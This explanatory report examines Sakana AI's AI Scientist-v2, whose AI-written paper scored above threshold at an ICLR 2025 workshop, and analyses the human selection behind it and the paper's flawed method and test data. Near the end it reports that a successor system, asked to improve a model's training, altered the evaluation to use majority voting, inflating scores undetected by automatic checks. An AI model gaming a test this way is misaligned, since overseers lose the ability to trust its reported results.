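# Sakana AI's AI-written paper at an ICLR 2025 workshop

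## What happened at the ICLR 2025 workshop?

In early 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three research papers to a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading machine learning conferences. An AI system, AI Scientist-v2, had written all three. The workshop's organizers had agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that a few submissions were AI-written, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which would normally have been high enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it, as agreed with the organizers beforehand, and announced in March 2025 that an AI-written paper had passed peer review.

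AI Scientist-v2 consists of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and a program that directs them to propose an idea, code and run experiments, and write a paper. Sakana developed it with Jeff Clune and Cong Lu of the University of British Columbia and Jakob Foerster and Chris Lu of Oxford. The company had introduced the first AI Scientist in August 2024 (The Decoder, *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal*). That version also produced complete papers, but the team did not send them to a conference. In their technical report on the second version, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) list the first version's human evaluation as "Not Submitted". A program written by the team scored those papers instead. The workshop was therefore the first time that human reviewers outside the team judged the system's work through a conference's ordinary procedure.

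### Peer review, workshops and the main conference

Scientists use peer review to decide what deserves publication. A journal or conference sends each submission to a few researchers in the same field, who assess it in writing, score it and recommend acceptance or rejection. The reviewing is often double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. Someone with more authority then reads the reviews and makes the final decision, a step known as the meta-review. At a large conference, a senior researcher called an area chair does this, but at the ICLR 2025 workshop the organizers did it.

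The prestigious outlets in computer science are conferences, rather than journals as in most sciences, and a paper in ICLR's main conference track counts as a full, archival publication. Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside the conference. Each has its own topic, organizers and reviewers, and the bar for acceptance is lower. ICLR describes them in its *Call for Workshops* as "an informal, cutting edge venue for discussion of works in progress". Many papers start at a workshop and later reach a main conference in a more finished form.

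The participating workshop was "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), part of a series on negative results, or findings that a method did not work as its inventors had hoped. The 2025 topic was the failures of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) in practical use. According to ICLR's workshop page, the series aims to promote "slow science" and a culture in which researchers share what went wrong.

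### The agreement and the notice to reviewers

Sakana asked workshop organizers for permission before submitting its papers. The ICBINB workshop agreed, but at least one other ICLR workshop refused. Ashwinee Panda, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Maryland who was organizing the workshop that refused, wrote about the request and refusal on X, and TechCrunch reported the post in *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025). The team later stated that it submitted only to ICBINB.

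Sakana AI set out the terms in its announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). It agreed with the organizers to submit only three papers, so as not to overburden the reviewers, and its staff would choose them from a larger set that the system had produced. Reviewers would know that some papers might come from an AI, but not whether theirs did. After the review, Sakana would withdraw the AI-written papers whatever their scores, and the organizers would formally reject them without further consideration. The papers would not appear on OpenReview, the website where ICLR and its workshops make submissions public. An ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the study. Sakana said it chose ICBINB because the workshop covered a wide range of topics, while most keep to a single narrow one, and because it thought negative results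 were worth publishing in their own right.

The ICBINB organizers described their side of the agreement in their guidelines for reviewers. In a section headed "AI-Generated Papers", they said they had included 3 AI-generated papers among the workshop's 43 submissions as "a small experiment", which they thought suited the workshop's theme. They told reviewers that they were unlikely to receive one of these papers, and that anyone who didn't want to review one could write to the organizers by February 11 to have it reassigned. They also said that the central ICLR workshop chairs had approved the arrangement, whereas Sakana's account refers less specifically to "ICLR leadership". The same page repeated ICLR's general rule that language models are not eligible for authorship.

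According to the ICBINB workshop's home page, *Why don’t deep learning approaches always deliver as expected*, authors had until February 6, 2025 to submit, the review period ran from February 7 to February 28, and decisions were due on March 5. Reviewers could opt out until the fifth day of the review period.

The technical report gives conflicting accounts of what the reviewers knew. In their description of the blind review, Yamada and colleagues write that the organizers told reviewers in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated and let them opt out. Two paragraphs later, they write that reviewers learned of the experiment "only after peer review". The guidelines page supports the first statement. Its notice gives an opt-out deadline of February 11, which would make no sense if the notice had been posted after the reviews were in, and it uses the word "experiment". The second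 statement is therefore wrong as written, though the team may have meant that reviewers learned the particulars later, since the notice does not mention Sakana. Two of the three people who reviewed the successful paper later gave the team permission to print their reviews, and the third did not reply, so by then someone must have told them what they had been reading. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, keeps only the first account, that reviewers knew a small number of submissions were AI-generated, did not know which, and could decline to review them.

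### The scores

Three reviewers scored each of the three papers on a scale up to 10, where 6 meant "marginally above acceptance threshold" and 7 meant "good paper, accept". Sakana AI posted the papers and their scores on the code-sharing site GitHub, in *The AI Scientist* (2025).

| Paper | Average | Reviewers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization | 6.33 | 6, 7, 6 |
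| Real-World Challenges in Pest Detection Using Deep Learning | 4.67 | 3, 7, 4 |
| Unveiling the Impact of Label Noise on Model Calibration in Deep Learning | 3.00 | 3, 3, 3 |

The workshop generally accepted papers whose average score was above a certain threshold. Only the first paper, which reports a failed attempt to make neural networks generalize better, cleared it. One reviewer gave the pest detection paper a 7, as high as any score the successful paper received, but the other two gave it a 3 and a 4. None of the reviewers supported the label noise paper.

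Yamada and colleagues place the successful paper in roughly the top 45% of submissions, which would make it about nineteenth of 43. A year later, when the *Nature* article appeared, Sakana AI announced that the paper had "scored higher than 55% of human-authored papers". The two figures are compatible. A paper ranked nineteenth has 24 below it. Two of those were also Sakana's, and the other 22 make up 55% of the 40 papers by humans.

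### From the announcement to the article in Nature

Sakana's March 2025 announcement included the scores, the team's own critical reviews of all three papers and an account of the withdrawal. By March 19, TechCrunch was reporting complaints from academics about companies that used peer review to advertise their products. On April 7, Sakana released the technical report and code for AI Scientist-v2.

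The company had also promised to give a talk at the workshop, which took place in Singapore on April 28, and it appears to have done so. ICLR's programme lists the talk under Yutaro Yamada, a research scientist at Sakana and first author of the technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2*. In the abstract, Yamada described the success at the workshop but cautioned that checking the system's output takes a great deal of time, and that the system has trouble producing "genuinely novel, high-impact hypotheses" and justifying its design choices. The organizers had planned to keep the press out so that participants could speak freely, but recordings of all the sessions later went online.

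The organizers do not seem to have published an account of the experiment. The obvious place for one was the workshop's proceedings, PMLR's *Proceedings on "I Can't Believe It's Not Better"* (2025), but its 14 papers include no report on the experiment and, in keeping with the agreement, none of Sakana's three papers. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* quoted Aaron Schein, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, as one of the ICBINB organizers. But ICLR does not list Schein among the nine organizers of the 2025 workshop, and his quoted remarks concern AI-written papers in general. Apart from the short notice to reviewers, nearly everything on record about the organizers' role comes from Sakana and its partners.

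The team submitted an article on the whole project, covering both versions of the system, to *Nature* on July 8, 2025. The journal accepted it on February 11, 2026 and published it online on March 25. That article had human authors and went through full peer review.

### In what sense the workshop accepted the paper

Sakana withdrew the paper before it was published, although the company's headline in March 2025 announced a "peer-reviewed scientific publication". The paper also didn't complete peer review. The organizers knew that it came from AI Scientist-v2 and that Sakana would withdraw it, so they did not carry out a meta-review or make the acceptance decision that even a well-scored submission needs.

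The team has described this gap in three different ways. In its announcement, Sakana AI defined "passing peer review" in a footnote as an average score above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and conceded in both the footnote and the main text that the organizers could "in theory" still have rejected the paper. A month later, in the technical report, Yamada and colleagues wrote without that reservation that the paper "would have been accepted after meta-review were it human-generated". Their table comparing the two systems uses the careful phrase "Workshop Acceptance-Worthy", but elsewhere in the report they refer to "the accepted paper". In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues cite the organizers as saying that the workshop would "in all likelihood" have accepted the paper had it not been withdrawn.

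The *Nature* wording is the best supported of the three. The organizers knew how they had treated other papers with similar scores, and the ranking supports their opinion. ICBINB accepted about 70% of its submissions, so a paper slightly above the middle was comfortably above the cutoff. Still, the organizers' opinion is known only through the authors who benefit from it, and they never had to make the actual decision. A meta-reviewer who read the paper closely might have noticed some of the faults that Sakana's researchers later found in it. The workshop would very probably have accepted the paper, but it is wrong to say that it did.

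Lu and colleagues describe the outcome inconsistently, even in *Nature*. Their abstract says that the manuscript "passed the first round of peer review", which is accurate because the second step, a meta-review, did not take place. But in the caption to a picture of the paper they write that it "was accepted via peer review", and in their discussion of limitations they write that one submission of three "was accepted". Journalists also used "accepted". Scientific American reported that the team had submitted three papers and that "One was accepted", adding in brackets that the team had withdrawn them all after the review.

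The Autoscience Institute, a competing startup with an AI system called Carl, had papers at other ICLR 2025 workshops and claimed to have produced the first peer-reviewed AI research. *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the company distinguished its results from Sakana's partly by saying that Carl's papers had gone through meta-review. Autoscience acknowledged minor human edits to citations and formatting, whereas Sakana maintains that nobody changed a word of its submissions. Which company came first depends on whether a completed review decision or the absence of human editing matters more.

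Sakana said from the start that, "to our knowledge", this was the first paper written wholly by AI to pass peer review. Lu and colleagues do not repeat that claim in the published *Nature* article's account of the workshop, where they describe "an example of a fully AI-generated paper" that got through a peer-review process. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) make the claim again in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the version of the article that the team posted in June 2026, calling the result the first case of a paper written wholly by AI that "passed a standard scientific peer-review process".

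## Was the paper written entirely by AI?

The developers of AI Scientist-v2 say that it wrote every word of the paper and all the code behind it, and that nobody edited either. But people wrote instructions for this particular workshop, chose three ideas out of many, and selected three of the 37 resulting manuscripts to submit. It is fair to call the text AI-written, but the paper's success does not show how often the system would produce such a paper without this human involvement.

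### How the system produces a paper

The system begins by proposing ideas. It receives a description of a topic, in this case the theme of the ICBINB workshop, and written instructions to propose research that an academic laboratory could afford to carry out. The instructions require the language model to search Semantic Scholar, an online index of scientific papers, for similar published work at least once before it settles on an idea. The model then criticizes and revises its proposal over several rounds. The result is a short document with a title, hypothesis, abstract, list of experiments and list of risks.

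The idea behind the successful paper was to add a penalty when training neural networks, in the hope that they would better handle new combinations of familiar parts. The proposal included tests on two standard sets of artificial language tasks and on machine translation, but in the finished paper the system tested the penalty only on arithmetic expressions that its own code had generated.

The experiments have four stages. In the technical report, Yamada and colleagues give each stage its own goal, stopping rule and maximum number of attempts.

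| Stage | What the system does | When the stage ends | Maximum attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Writes a simple version of the experiment | One version runs successfully | 21 |
| Tuning | Adjusts settings such as the length of training | Training is stable and the code works on at least two datasets | 12 |
| Main experiments | Tests the idea itself | The budget runs out | 12 |
| Ablations | Removes or changes one component at a time to see how much it matters | The budget runs out | 12 |

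Within each stage, the system tries many versions of the experiment. For each one, a language model writes a plan and the code to carry it out, then the system runs the code. If the code crashes, the system saves the error message and marks the attempt as "buggy". If the code works, the system graphs the results and passes the graphs to a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text. If that model finds a graph unlabeled or misleading, the system also marks the attempt as buggy.

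The system then picks several earlier attempts to continue from, fixing errors in those that were buggy and trying to improve the experiment in those that worked. A language model decides which working versions are the most promising, based on their results, how training went and the quality of the graphs. Several new versions can branch off from the same older one, so the attempts form a tree, and computer scientists call this a tree search. The first AI Scientist, by contrast, always built on its latest experiment.

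At the end of a stage, a language model selects the best version, and the next stage starts from there. The system also repeats the best experiments with different random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices), so that the paper can report averages and how much the results vary.

After the experiments, the system combines the results into final figures and writes the whole paper in one pass. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, then revises the draft several times. For each revision, it receives a list of formatting errors, the current page count, the workshop's four-page limit and comments from the vision-language model. The vision-language model checks every figure against its caption and the text that mentions it, and looks for duplicate figures. The system could therefore fit the paper to the page limit without a human editor.

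### Which models it used

In the technical report's appendix, Yamada and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model that wrote the code and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the one that gave feedback and summarized results. Each attempt could run for up to an hour, and the system could make at most three repairs in a row. A complete paper took from several hours to the limit of 15 hours. The system ran several attempts at once, so it could fit up to 57 into that time.

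The methods section of the June 2026 version of the *Nature* article describes a newer configuration, in which OpenAI's o3 generates ideas and criticizes code and Claude Sonnet 4 writes code. Neither model can have produced the workshop papers, because the version numbers listed there contain the dates April 16 and May 14, 2025, weeks after the workshop's reviews were in. The article's supplement lists the limits for the ICLR experiment separately, and they match those in the technical report.

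### What people did

In its announcement, Sakana AI said its researchers "merely gave [the AI] the broad topic" and picked three papers to submit. The team's later accounts show that the researchers did considerably more.

The researchers first had the system generate ideas from the workshop's theme, all of which concerned core machine learning. Since the workshop's organizers also wanted papers on practical uses, the researchers changed the prompt to favor fields such as agriculture, finance and public health, and generated a second batch. They also looked for suitable real-world data on Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets, because the system could not easily obtain such data itself. They then chose an idea that suited a dataset of crop pests. This help with data was for the pest detection paper, not the successful one.

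The researchers also wrote a special prompt for the writing stage. In it, they named the ICBINB workshop, explained that the organizers wanted "negative or inconclusive results", gave advice on every section from the title to the appendix, and told the model to represent the results accurately. Human authors would learn much of this from a call for papers, so the prompt does not make the researchers co-authors. But it helped a system whose original idea had failed, because it made clear that a failed idea was still worth writing up.

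The number of ideas the researchers chose from is uncertain. In the technical report, Yamada and colleagues wrote that each batch contained about 20 ideas, or about 40 in total. In the supplement to the June 2026 version of the *Nature* article, they give much larger numbers and also count the experiments and manuscripts. The team selected one idea, one experiment and one manuscript for each submission.

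| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experiments tried | Manuscripts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization (the successful paper) | 25, shared with label noise | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | 25, shared with compositional regularization | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

By this count, the system generated 161 ideas. The team does not explain the difference, but the later figures are exact and come with a breakdown, so they are probably more accurate. They also conflict with the technical report's description of the process, in which the team ran each idea several times and got one manuscript from each run. Eight experiments cannot yield 24 manuscripts that way, so the system must have written up at least some of them more than once.

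The supplement also describes how the researchers made their choices. They first considered whether an idea suited the workshop and whether current language models could realistically carry it out. They then rejected experiments whose code produced errors or did not faithfully test the hypothesis. Finally, they rejected manuscripts with broken citations, missing or repeated figures, or the wrong length. Deciding whether code really tests a hypothesis takes scientific judgment, unlike routine formatting checks. The researchers still missed a serious flaw in the successful paper's test data before it went to reviewers.

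People may have supplied some starting code as well. The team says that AI Scientist-v2, unlike the first version, does not depend on code templates written by humans. The blogger lovkush found human-written code in the examples that Sakana released with the system (*Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*), and the prompt for generating ideas still specifies proposals that can start "from the provided codebase". But lovkush notes that this code is generic enough to serve for many research questions, whereas each old template contained a complete experiment for the system to extend. Even if the workshop runs started from such code, the system would still have come up with the research idea and the experiments.

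### Does the selection matter?

Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, pointed out that Sakana's staff had used their own judgment to pick the papers they thought would do well, the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua (2025) reported in March 2025. He thought the experiment showed that people and AI can be effective together, not that AI can produce scientific papers alone.

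In the technical report that April, Yamada and colleagues defended their selection of papers. They argued that choosing among finished papers does not change the papers themselves, and compared it to a professor deciding which of many students' papers are ready to submit. They added that they could have avoided even this step by sending every paper to peer review, but did not want to. They wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that survived peer review, "and not what fraction of the time it can do so".

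This is a good answer on the question of authorship. Selecting a manuscript does not change its text, and nobody has produced evidence that the researchers altered it. If Guzdial meant that people helped to write the paper, the selection is not evidence of that.

The comparison with a professor is less helpful to the team when judging the system's ability. If a professor submits the best of 24 student papers and it does well, that shows that one student did good work but is little evidence about the other 23. Here the same system wrote all 24, so the discarded manuscripts are also evidence of its ability. Nobody outside the team reviewed them, and they were presumably worse on average than the ones the researchers chose. Even among the three chosen papers, only one scored above the acceptance threshold. The researchers also had by far the most drafts to choose from for that paper, although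 three papers are too few to show that this made the difference.

In the supplement, Yamada and colleagues argue that without any filtering the same papers would have existed, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is true, but someone would still have had to find the good papers among many more manuscripts. The three selected ideas led to about 12 manuscripts each. At that rate, all 161 ideas would have led to nearly 2,000, compared with the 40 papers that human authors submitted.

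A system that could reliably choose its own best work would largely answer Guzdial's objection. The team has built an automated reviewer, a language model that scores papers according to a conference's guidelines. With its usual instructions, it rated all three submissions below the standard for a leading conference. After the researchers adjusted the instructions for a workshop, it judged that only the successful paper met the standard. This is encouraging, but the test covered only three papers that people had already selected from the full set of 37. The automated reviewer described in the article uses o4-mini, a model from April 2025, so the researchers probably already knew the human scores when they adjusted the instructions.

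Sakana has acknowledged that the system often fails. In a GitHub note, which lovkush quotes, the company says that AI Scientist-v2 has "lower success rates" than the first version and does not necessarily write better papers, especially when the first version has a good template to work from. But the second version can explore a wider range of topics.

### The successor and its human supervisors

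Sakana's next system relies more openly on people. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that coordinates several coding agents, AI systems that write and run software over long periods. Researchers can let it work alone or use it as a tool. Outside reviewers have judged only one paper from this project, which the Artificial Life conference ALIFE accepted in 2026. Researchers produced that paper by using a development version of the system as a tool.

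Human researchers chose the topic. They wanted to extend Error Diffusion, an older way to train neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each connection should change. They also picked the benchmarks and wrote rules for what counted as a valid result, including one that barred the Agentic Scientist from using backpropagation indirectly. Within those rules, the system proposed methods, wrote the code, ran the experiments, studied the failures and drew the graphs. It found a way to make Error Diffusion sort data into more than two categories, and reached 96.7% accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits. The researchers then moved the best version to a new setting, where networks learn by trial and error to control simulated robots and play a game, and the system adapted the method.

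Before submitting the paper, the researchers checked that the code matched the hypotheses and that the tables and figures matched the results. They added statistical tests and toned down overstated claims. For example, they changed the system's claim that its method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to say that the two performed equally well. They also checked every reference, removed several that did not support the text, and added missing ones, including the original work on Error Diffusion. In all, they inserted 664 words, or 17.5% of the length of the system's draft, and deleted 405.

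The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and the conference accepted the paper as a talk. The researchers then added another 1,329 words and deleted 630 in response to the reviews. Lange and colleagues stress that people used the system as a tool to produce this paper and remain responsible for it.

Unlike the workshop paper, the ALIFE paper went through a conference's full review process, but it cannot show what the system would achieve without supervision. The Agentic Scientist has also written papers on its own, but the scores Lange and colleagues report for those come from the automated reviewer. Their experiments also show why human checks still matter. In one task, the system was supposed to improve the training of a language model that solves mathematics problems. In two of three runs with one of the coding agents, it instead changed the test,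 letting the model answer each question several times and take a majority vote. This inflated the scores, and the system's automatic checks missed it. The researchers found the change only when they checked the code by hand.

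## What did the reviewers approve, and how much does their approval show?

The reviewers approved a short paper about an idea that did not work. They judged it from the manuscript, which misdescribes the method and contains a false statement about the test data. Sakana's researchers found the cause of both errors when they examined the code, but understated how serious the second was. The experiment could not show whether the idea helps neural networks generalize. The scores are therefore better evidence that AI Scientist-v2 can write a convincing workshop paper than that it can do sound research.

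### The method and the result

The paper is about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A child who understands addition can work out 3+4 without having seen that sum before. A neural network may only memorize the sums in its training data, so researchers normally test it on sums they left out of that data.

Yamada and colleagues reprint the whole paper in their technical report, with critical comments in the margins. The system trained a small LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. The network turns each symbol into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and updates an internal memory, called the hidden state. After reading an expression such as "3+4" or "7*2", it outputs a number, and the code counts the answer as correct if it is within 0.5 of the true result.

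The system's idea was that the hidden state should change only gradually as the network reads. It defined a penalty on the change from each step to the next:

$$L_{\text{comp}} = \frac{\|h_2 - h_1\|^2 + \|h_3 - h_2\|^2 + \dots + \|h_T - h_{T-1}\|^2}{T-1}$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state after symbol number $t$, and $T$ is the number of symbols in the expression. Training then minimized the sum of the ordinary error and the penalty:

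$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda L_{\text{comp}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight, and when it is zero the network trains without the penalty. The system's only argument for the penalty was that it would encourage "additive representations", which it described as a simple form of compositionality.

The training set had 1,000 random expressions and the test set had 200. Without the penalty, the network got about 84% of the test expressions right. With larger values of $\lambda$, the hidden state supposedly changed less from step to step, but accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. Accuracy was also lower on expressions with more of what the system called "operator complexity". The system wrote that the penalty might be competing with the network's main task, and recommended trying other penalties and harder data.

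### What the reviewers wrote

The more favorable of the two published reviews gave the paper a 7, with a confidence of 4 out of 5. The reviewer found the idea interesting and thought the experiments showed why it had failed. The reviewer also thought it important that operator complexity was a bottleneck, because a different kind of network might then help more than a penalty. The reviewer criticized the paper for giving too little intuition for why the penalty should work, not connecting the penalty clearly to operator complexity, and testing only one type of network.

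The other published review is two paragraphs long. The reviewer gave the paper a 6, mostly because the paper suited the workshop and would be interesting to discuss there, and asked for experiments on other tasks. The reviewer's confidence was 2 out of 5, which on the workshop's scale meant the reviewer had "quite likely" not understood central parts of the paper. The third review is not public.

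Yamada and colleagues write in their summary that all the reviewers asked for a clearer justification of the penalty. The shorter review contains no such request, so at most two of the three reviewers made it.

Neither published review mentions a technical error. Some errors could be found only with the code, but others were visible in the manuscript. The first reviewer suggested trying a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, because its attention mechanism might help. Attention lets a network weigh all parts of its input when it produces an answer. The paper's appendix already included an LSTM with attention, and the graph there showed that it got every test expression right. The reviewer seems not to have looked closely at the appendix.

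### What the team found afterwards

Sakana's researchers compared the paper with its code and graphs. These are the main discrepancies they noted.

| What the system wrote | What the code or graphs show |
|---|---|
| The penalty applies to the hidden state | It applies to the embeddings of the input symbols |
| The test expressions were "not seen during training" | The code never checked for duplicates |
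| Adding attention leaves accuracy about the same | Accuracy is 100% with attention and about 85% without |
| Larger embeddings do not consistently improve accuracy | They improve it, although the gain levels off |
| The system tested penalty weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | It tested 0.01 instead |
| A graph compares several dropout rates (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training) | The graph shows only the best configuration |

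The system also credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. Sakana AI called this kind of mistake "embarrassing".

The first discrepancy changes what the experiment tested. An embedding belongs to a single symbol and does not depend on the rest of the expression. In "3+4", the code penalized the difference between the embeddings of "3" and "+", and then between those of "+" and "4". Over many expressions, this pushes the embeddings of all the digits and operators closer together. The network relies on their differences to tell the symbols apart, so it is unsurprising that the penalty sometimes hurt performance. The penalty affects the hidden state only indirectly, so the idea in the paper remains untested. The more favorable reviewer was misled on this point and described the method as "squeezing" the hidden state.

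Operator complexity may also mean something different from what readers would assume. The paper refers to expressions with "varying numbers of operators", which suggests longer sums such as 3+4*2, but the function that Yamada and colleagues print from the code always generates one operation on two digits. If the experiments on complexity used this function, a more complex dataset only mixed more kinds of operation. Multiplication also produces larger answers than addition, up to 81 instead of 18, and this alone could make it harder for the network to get within 0.5 of the right answer.

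The team nevertheless called the paper "technically sound". It gave the paper 5 out of 10 by workshop standards (a borderline accept) and 4 out of 10 by main-conference standards (a borderline reject). Both scores are lower than any the workshop's reviewers gave it.

### How much of the test data had the network already seen?

The researchers generated the data ten times with addition and multiplication and found that, on average, "about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set". Almost none of the other 43% was a valid test either. The team did not publish the following calculation, but it needs only the printed code and the sizes of the two datasets.

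The code builds each expression from two digits between 1 and 9 and one of two operators, which allows 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 different expressions. The training set contains 1,000 random draws from these 162, so each expression appears about six times on average. The chance that a particular expression never appears is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%. On average, therefore, fewer than one of the 200 test items is missing from the training set.

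The 57% figure probably comes from counting each shared expression only once. The 200 test items are also random draws from the same 162 expressions, so many are repeats. On average they include about 115 different expressions, nearly all of which are also in the training set, and dividing 115 by 200 gives 57%. But the repeats should be counted too, because a repeated test item was still in the training set.

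The number of operators makes little difference. With all four basic operations there are 324 possible expressions, and about 95% of the test items would still have appeared in the training data.

Yamada and colleagues repeat the uncorrected 57% figure in the supplement to the June 2026 version of the *Nature* article. They add that the system did not account for the need to remove duplicates when so few expressions were possible. They also change the digits used in their check from 0–9 to 1–9. The new range matches the code and fits the explanation above, since the same way of counting would give about 63% with ten digits. They still write only that the overlap "could affect the reliability of the results". Elsewhere in the supplement, they credit all three submitted papers with "experimental rigor".

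Because of the overlap, the paper provides no evidence about generalization. A network that had memorized the training data perfectly would score nearly 100% on this test, whether or not it could handle a new sum. The ordinary network scored 84%, so it got about one in six of the sums wrong, even though it had been shown almost all of them in training. The penalty may well be useless for generalization, as the system concluded, but this experiment could not have revealed a benefit if there had been one.

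The team's follow-up has the same weakness. To find out why the network with attention did so well, the researchers reran the experiment with the numbers 10 to 19. Accuracy fell from 100% to 56% with attention, and from 85% to zero without it. They concluded that the original task had been too easy. But ten numbers and two operators allow only 200 expressions, so if the datasets were the same size as before, the network had again been trained on more than 99% of the test items. The follow-up shows that these expressions were harder to learn, but it doesn't test generalization.

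### A workshop for negative results

The ICBINB workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% in the main conference track. Sakana's researchers concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

Mike Cook, an AI researcher at King's College London, raised two further doubts to TechCrunch in March 2025. He said that workshops often rely on more junior reviewers, and that it is arguably easier for an AI to write convincingly about a failure than about a success. The reviewers' identities are not public, so people outside the workshop can't tell how experienced they were. One reviewer reported low confidence, but the one who gave the highest score was fairly confident in it.

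In a footnote to its announcement, Sakana AI defended choosing a workshop on negative results. It argued that science suffers when researchers have no reliable place to publish failed experiments, because they then hear only about the successes. It also considered negative results especially valuable when they exposed broader limits of deep learning.

Sakana is right that negative results deserve publication, but this does not answer Cook's point that they are easy to produce. If a method appears to work, readers have a reason to look for a mistake, and others who try to use it may find one. But a bug can make a method fail in the same way a bad idea would. Here the code penalized the wrong quantity and the test could not detect generalization, yet the result was what a careful study of a bad idea would have produced. A reviewer who sees only the manuscript has little chance of telling a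 flawed study from a careful one.

### What one success in three can show

Two of the three submissions fell short of acceptance, but this doesn't show that the system's papers were worse than the average human submission. If each paper had the workshop's ordinary 70% chance of acceptance, the chance that all three would fail would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, and the chance that exactly one would succeed would be 3 × 0.7 × 0.3², or 18.9%. Three typical human papers would therefore do this badly or worse about 22% of the time.

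The result is also compatible with a much weaker system. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of three would get in 27% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. People picked the three papers from 37 manuscripts, so they were not the random sample of the system's work that even this interval requires.

Acceptance is partly a matter of luck for human authors too. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference, which is as selective as ICLR, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. One committee accepted 206 of the papers in the comparison, and the other accepted only 99 of those 206. Approval from three workshop reviewers is therefore not enough to establish how good a paper is.

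### The automated reviewer

Since human reviews are scarce, the team uses its automated reviewer to measure the system's progress. In the *Nature* article, Yamada and colleagues compare the automated reviewer's decisions on past ICLR papers with the conference's own decisions. For a human benchmark, they use the NeurIPS experiment, treating one committee's decisions as correct and checking how often the other committee agreed.

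| | Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Rejected papers that it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The automated reviewer does as well as the humans on balanced accuracy, which gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight as groups. The team describes the automated reviewer's performance as "on par". The 2025 papers are the fairer test, because the language model behind the reviewer could not have seen the decisions on them during training.

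But human committees reject many papers that another committee would have accepted, while the automated reviewer accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. Accepting weak papers is the more worrying error in a tool for judging machine-written papers, where the main concern is work that looks better than it is. The balance between the two errors also depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. When the researchers told it to reject papers if in doubt, it accepted 18% of the rejected papers in that test instead of 45%, but it also rejected 41% of the accepted ones instead of 15%. The researchers kept the original instructions.

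The system's papers get higher scores from the automated reviewer when they are produced with newer language models and more experiments per paper. The team takes this as a strong sign that future versions of the system will be much better. But the higher scores could reflect better experiments or just better writing, because the reviewer is given only the finished manuscript. It could not have detected that the code penalized embeddings or that the test set repeated the training set. In the supplement, Yamada and colleagues themselves advise against taking the system's scientific content "at face value" and suggest treating its papers as hints of ideas worth pursuing.

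### Would reviewers with the code do better?

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) suggests that access to the code helps reviewers. In that study, 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several praised AI reviewers for checking the code. One wrote that an AI reviewer had found a bias in the computations that "no other reviewer could have found from reading the manuscript alone". Another thought the human reviewers were very good and that the AI surpassed them only in examining the code. These are the scientists' opinions of the reviews, and at least one was unsure whether the problem the AI reported was real. The papers were also not the work of an automated system. Still, the errors the scientists describe are of the same kind as those in the compositional regularization paper, where a simple search for duplicates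 would have exposed the overlap.

Automated code checks also make mistakes. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) surveys earlier projects in which AI agents tried to reproduce published results. Some led authors to confirm errors and correct their papers or code. The organizers of a project on papers from ICML, another leading machine learning conference, had to withdraw an accusation because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. In another test, agents that lacked the necessary materials sometimes copied the numbers from the paper instead of reproducing them.

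Rerunning the code would not have revealed the flaw in this case. When Sakana's researchers repeated the attention experiment, they got the same 100% as in the paper, even though the test was invalid. Finding the flaw required checking where the test data came from.

### Later systems

AI Scientist-v2 relied on models from 2024, and producing a paper of this standard has since become much easier. In *Where we're at*, a post to an online discussion group, a researcher describes telling Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do independent research without interruption. It produced a paper in about an hour. The researcher found the paper boring and rather thin, with experiments in only one domain, but found no major errors and thought it had "a decent chance" at CoG, FDG or AIIDE, three academic conferences. No conference had reviewed the paper, so this is only one person's prediction.

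Google's ScientistTwo, from September 2026, is a further sign of progress in automated research. But the ratings quoted for its papers come from AI reviewers, so they don't show how human experts would judge the work.

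## Why was the paper withdrawn, and was the experiment fair to reviewers?

Sakana withdrew the paper because it had promised before the review began that it would, whatever the scores. The errors its researchers found were not the reason. The company said that scientists had not yet agreed whether AI-written papers belong in the same venues as human ones, and that it did not want to set a precedent. The experiment was fair to the workshop's organizers, who were free to refuse. It was less fair to the reviewers, who could decline to review AI-written papers, but the notice in their guidelines did not name the company running the test.

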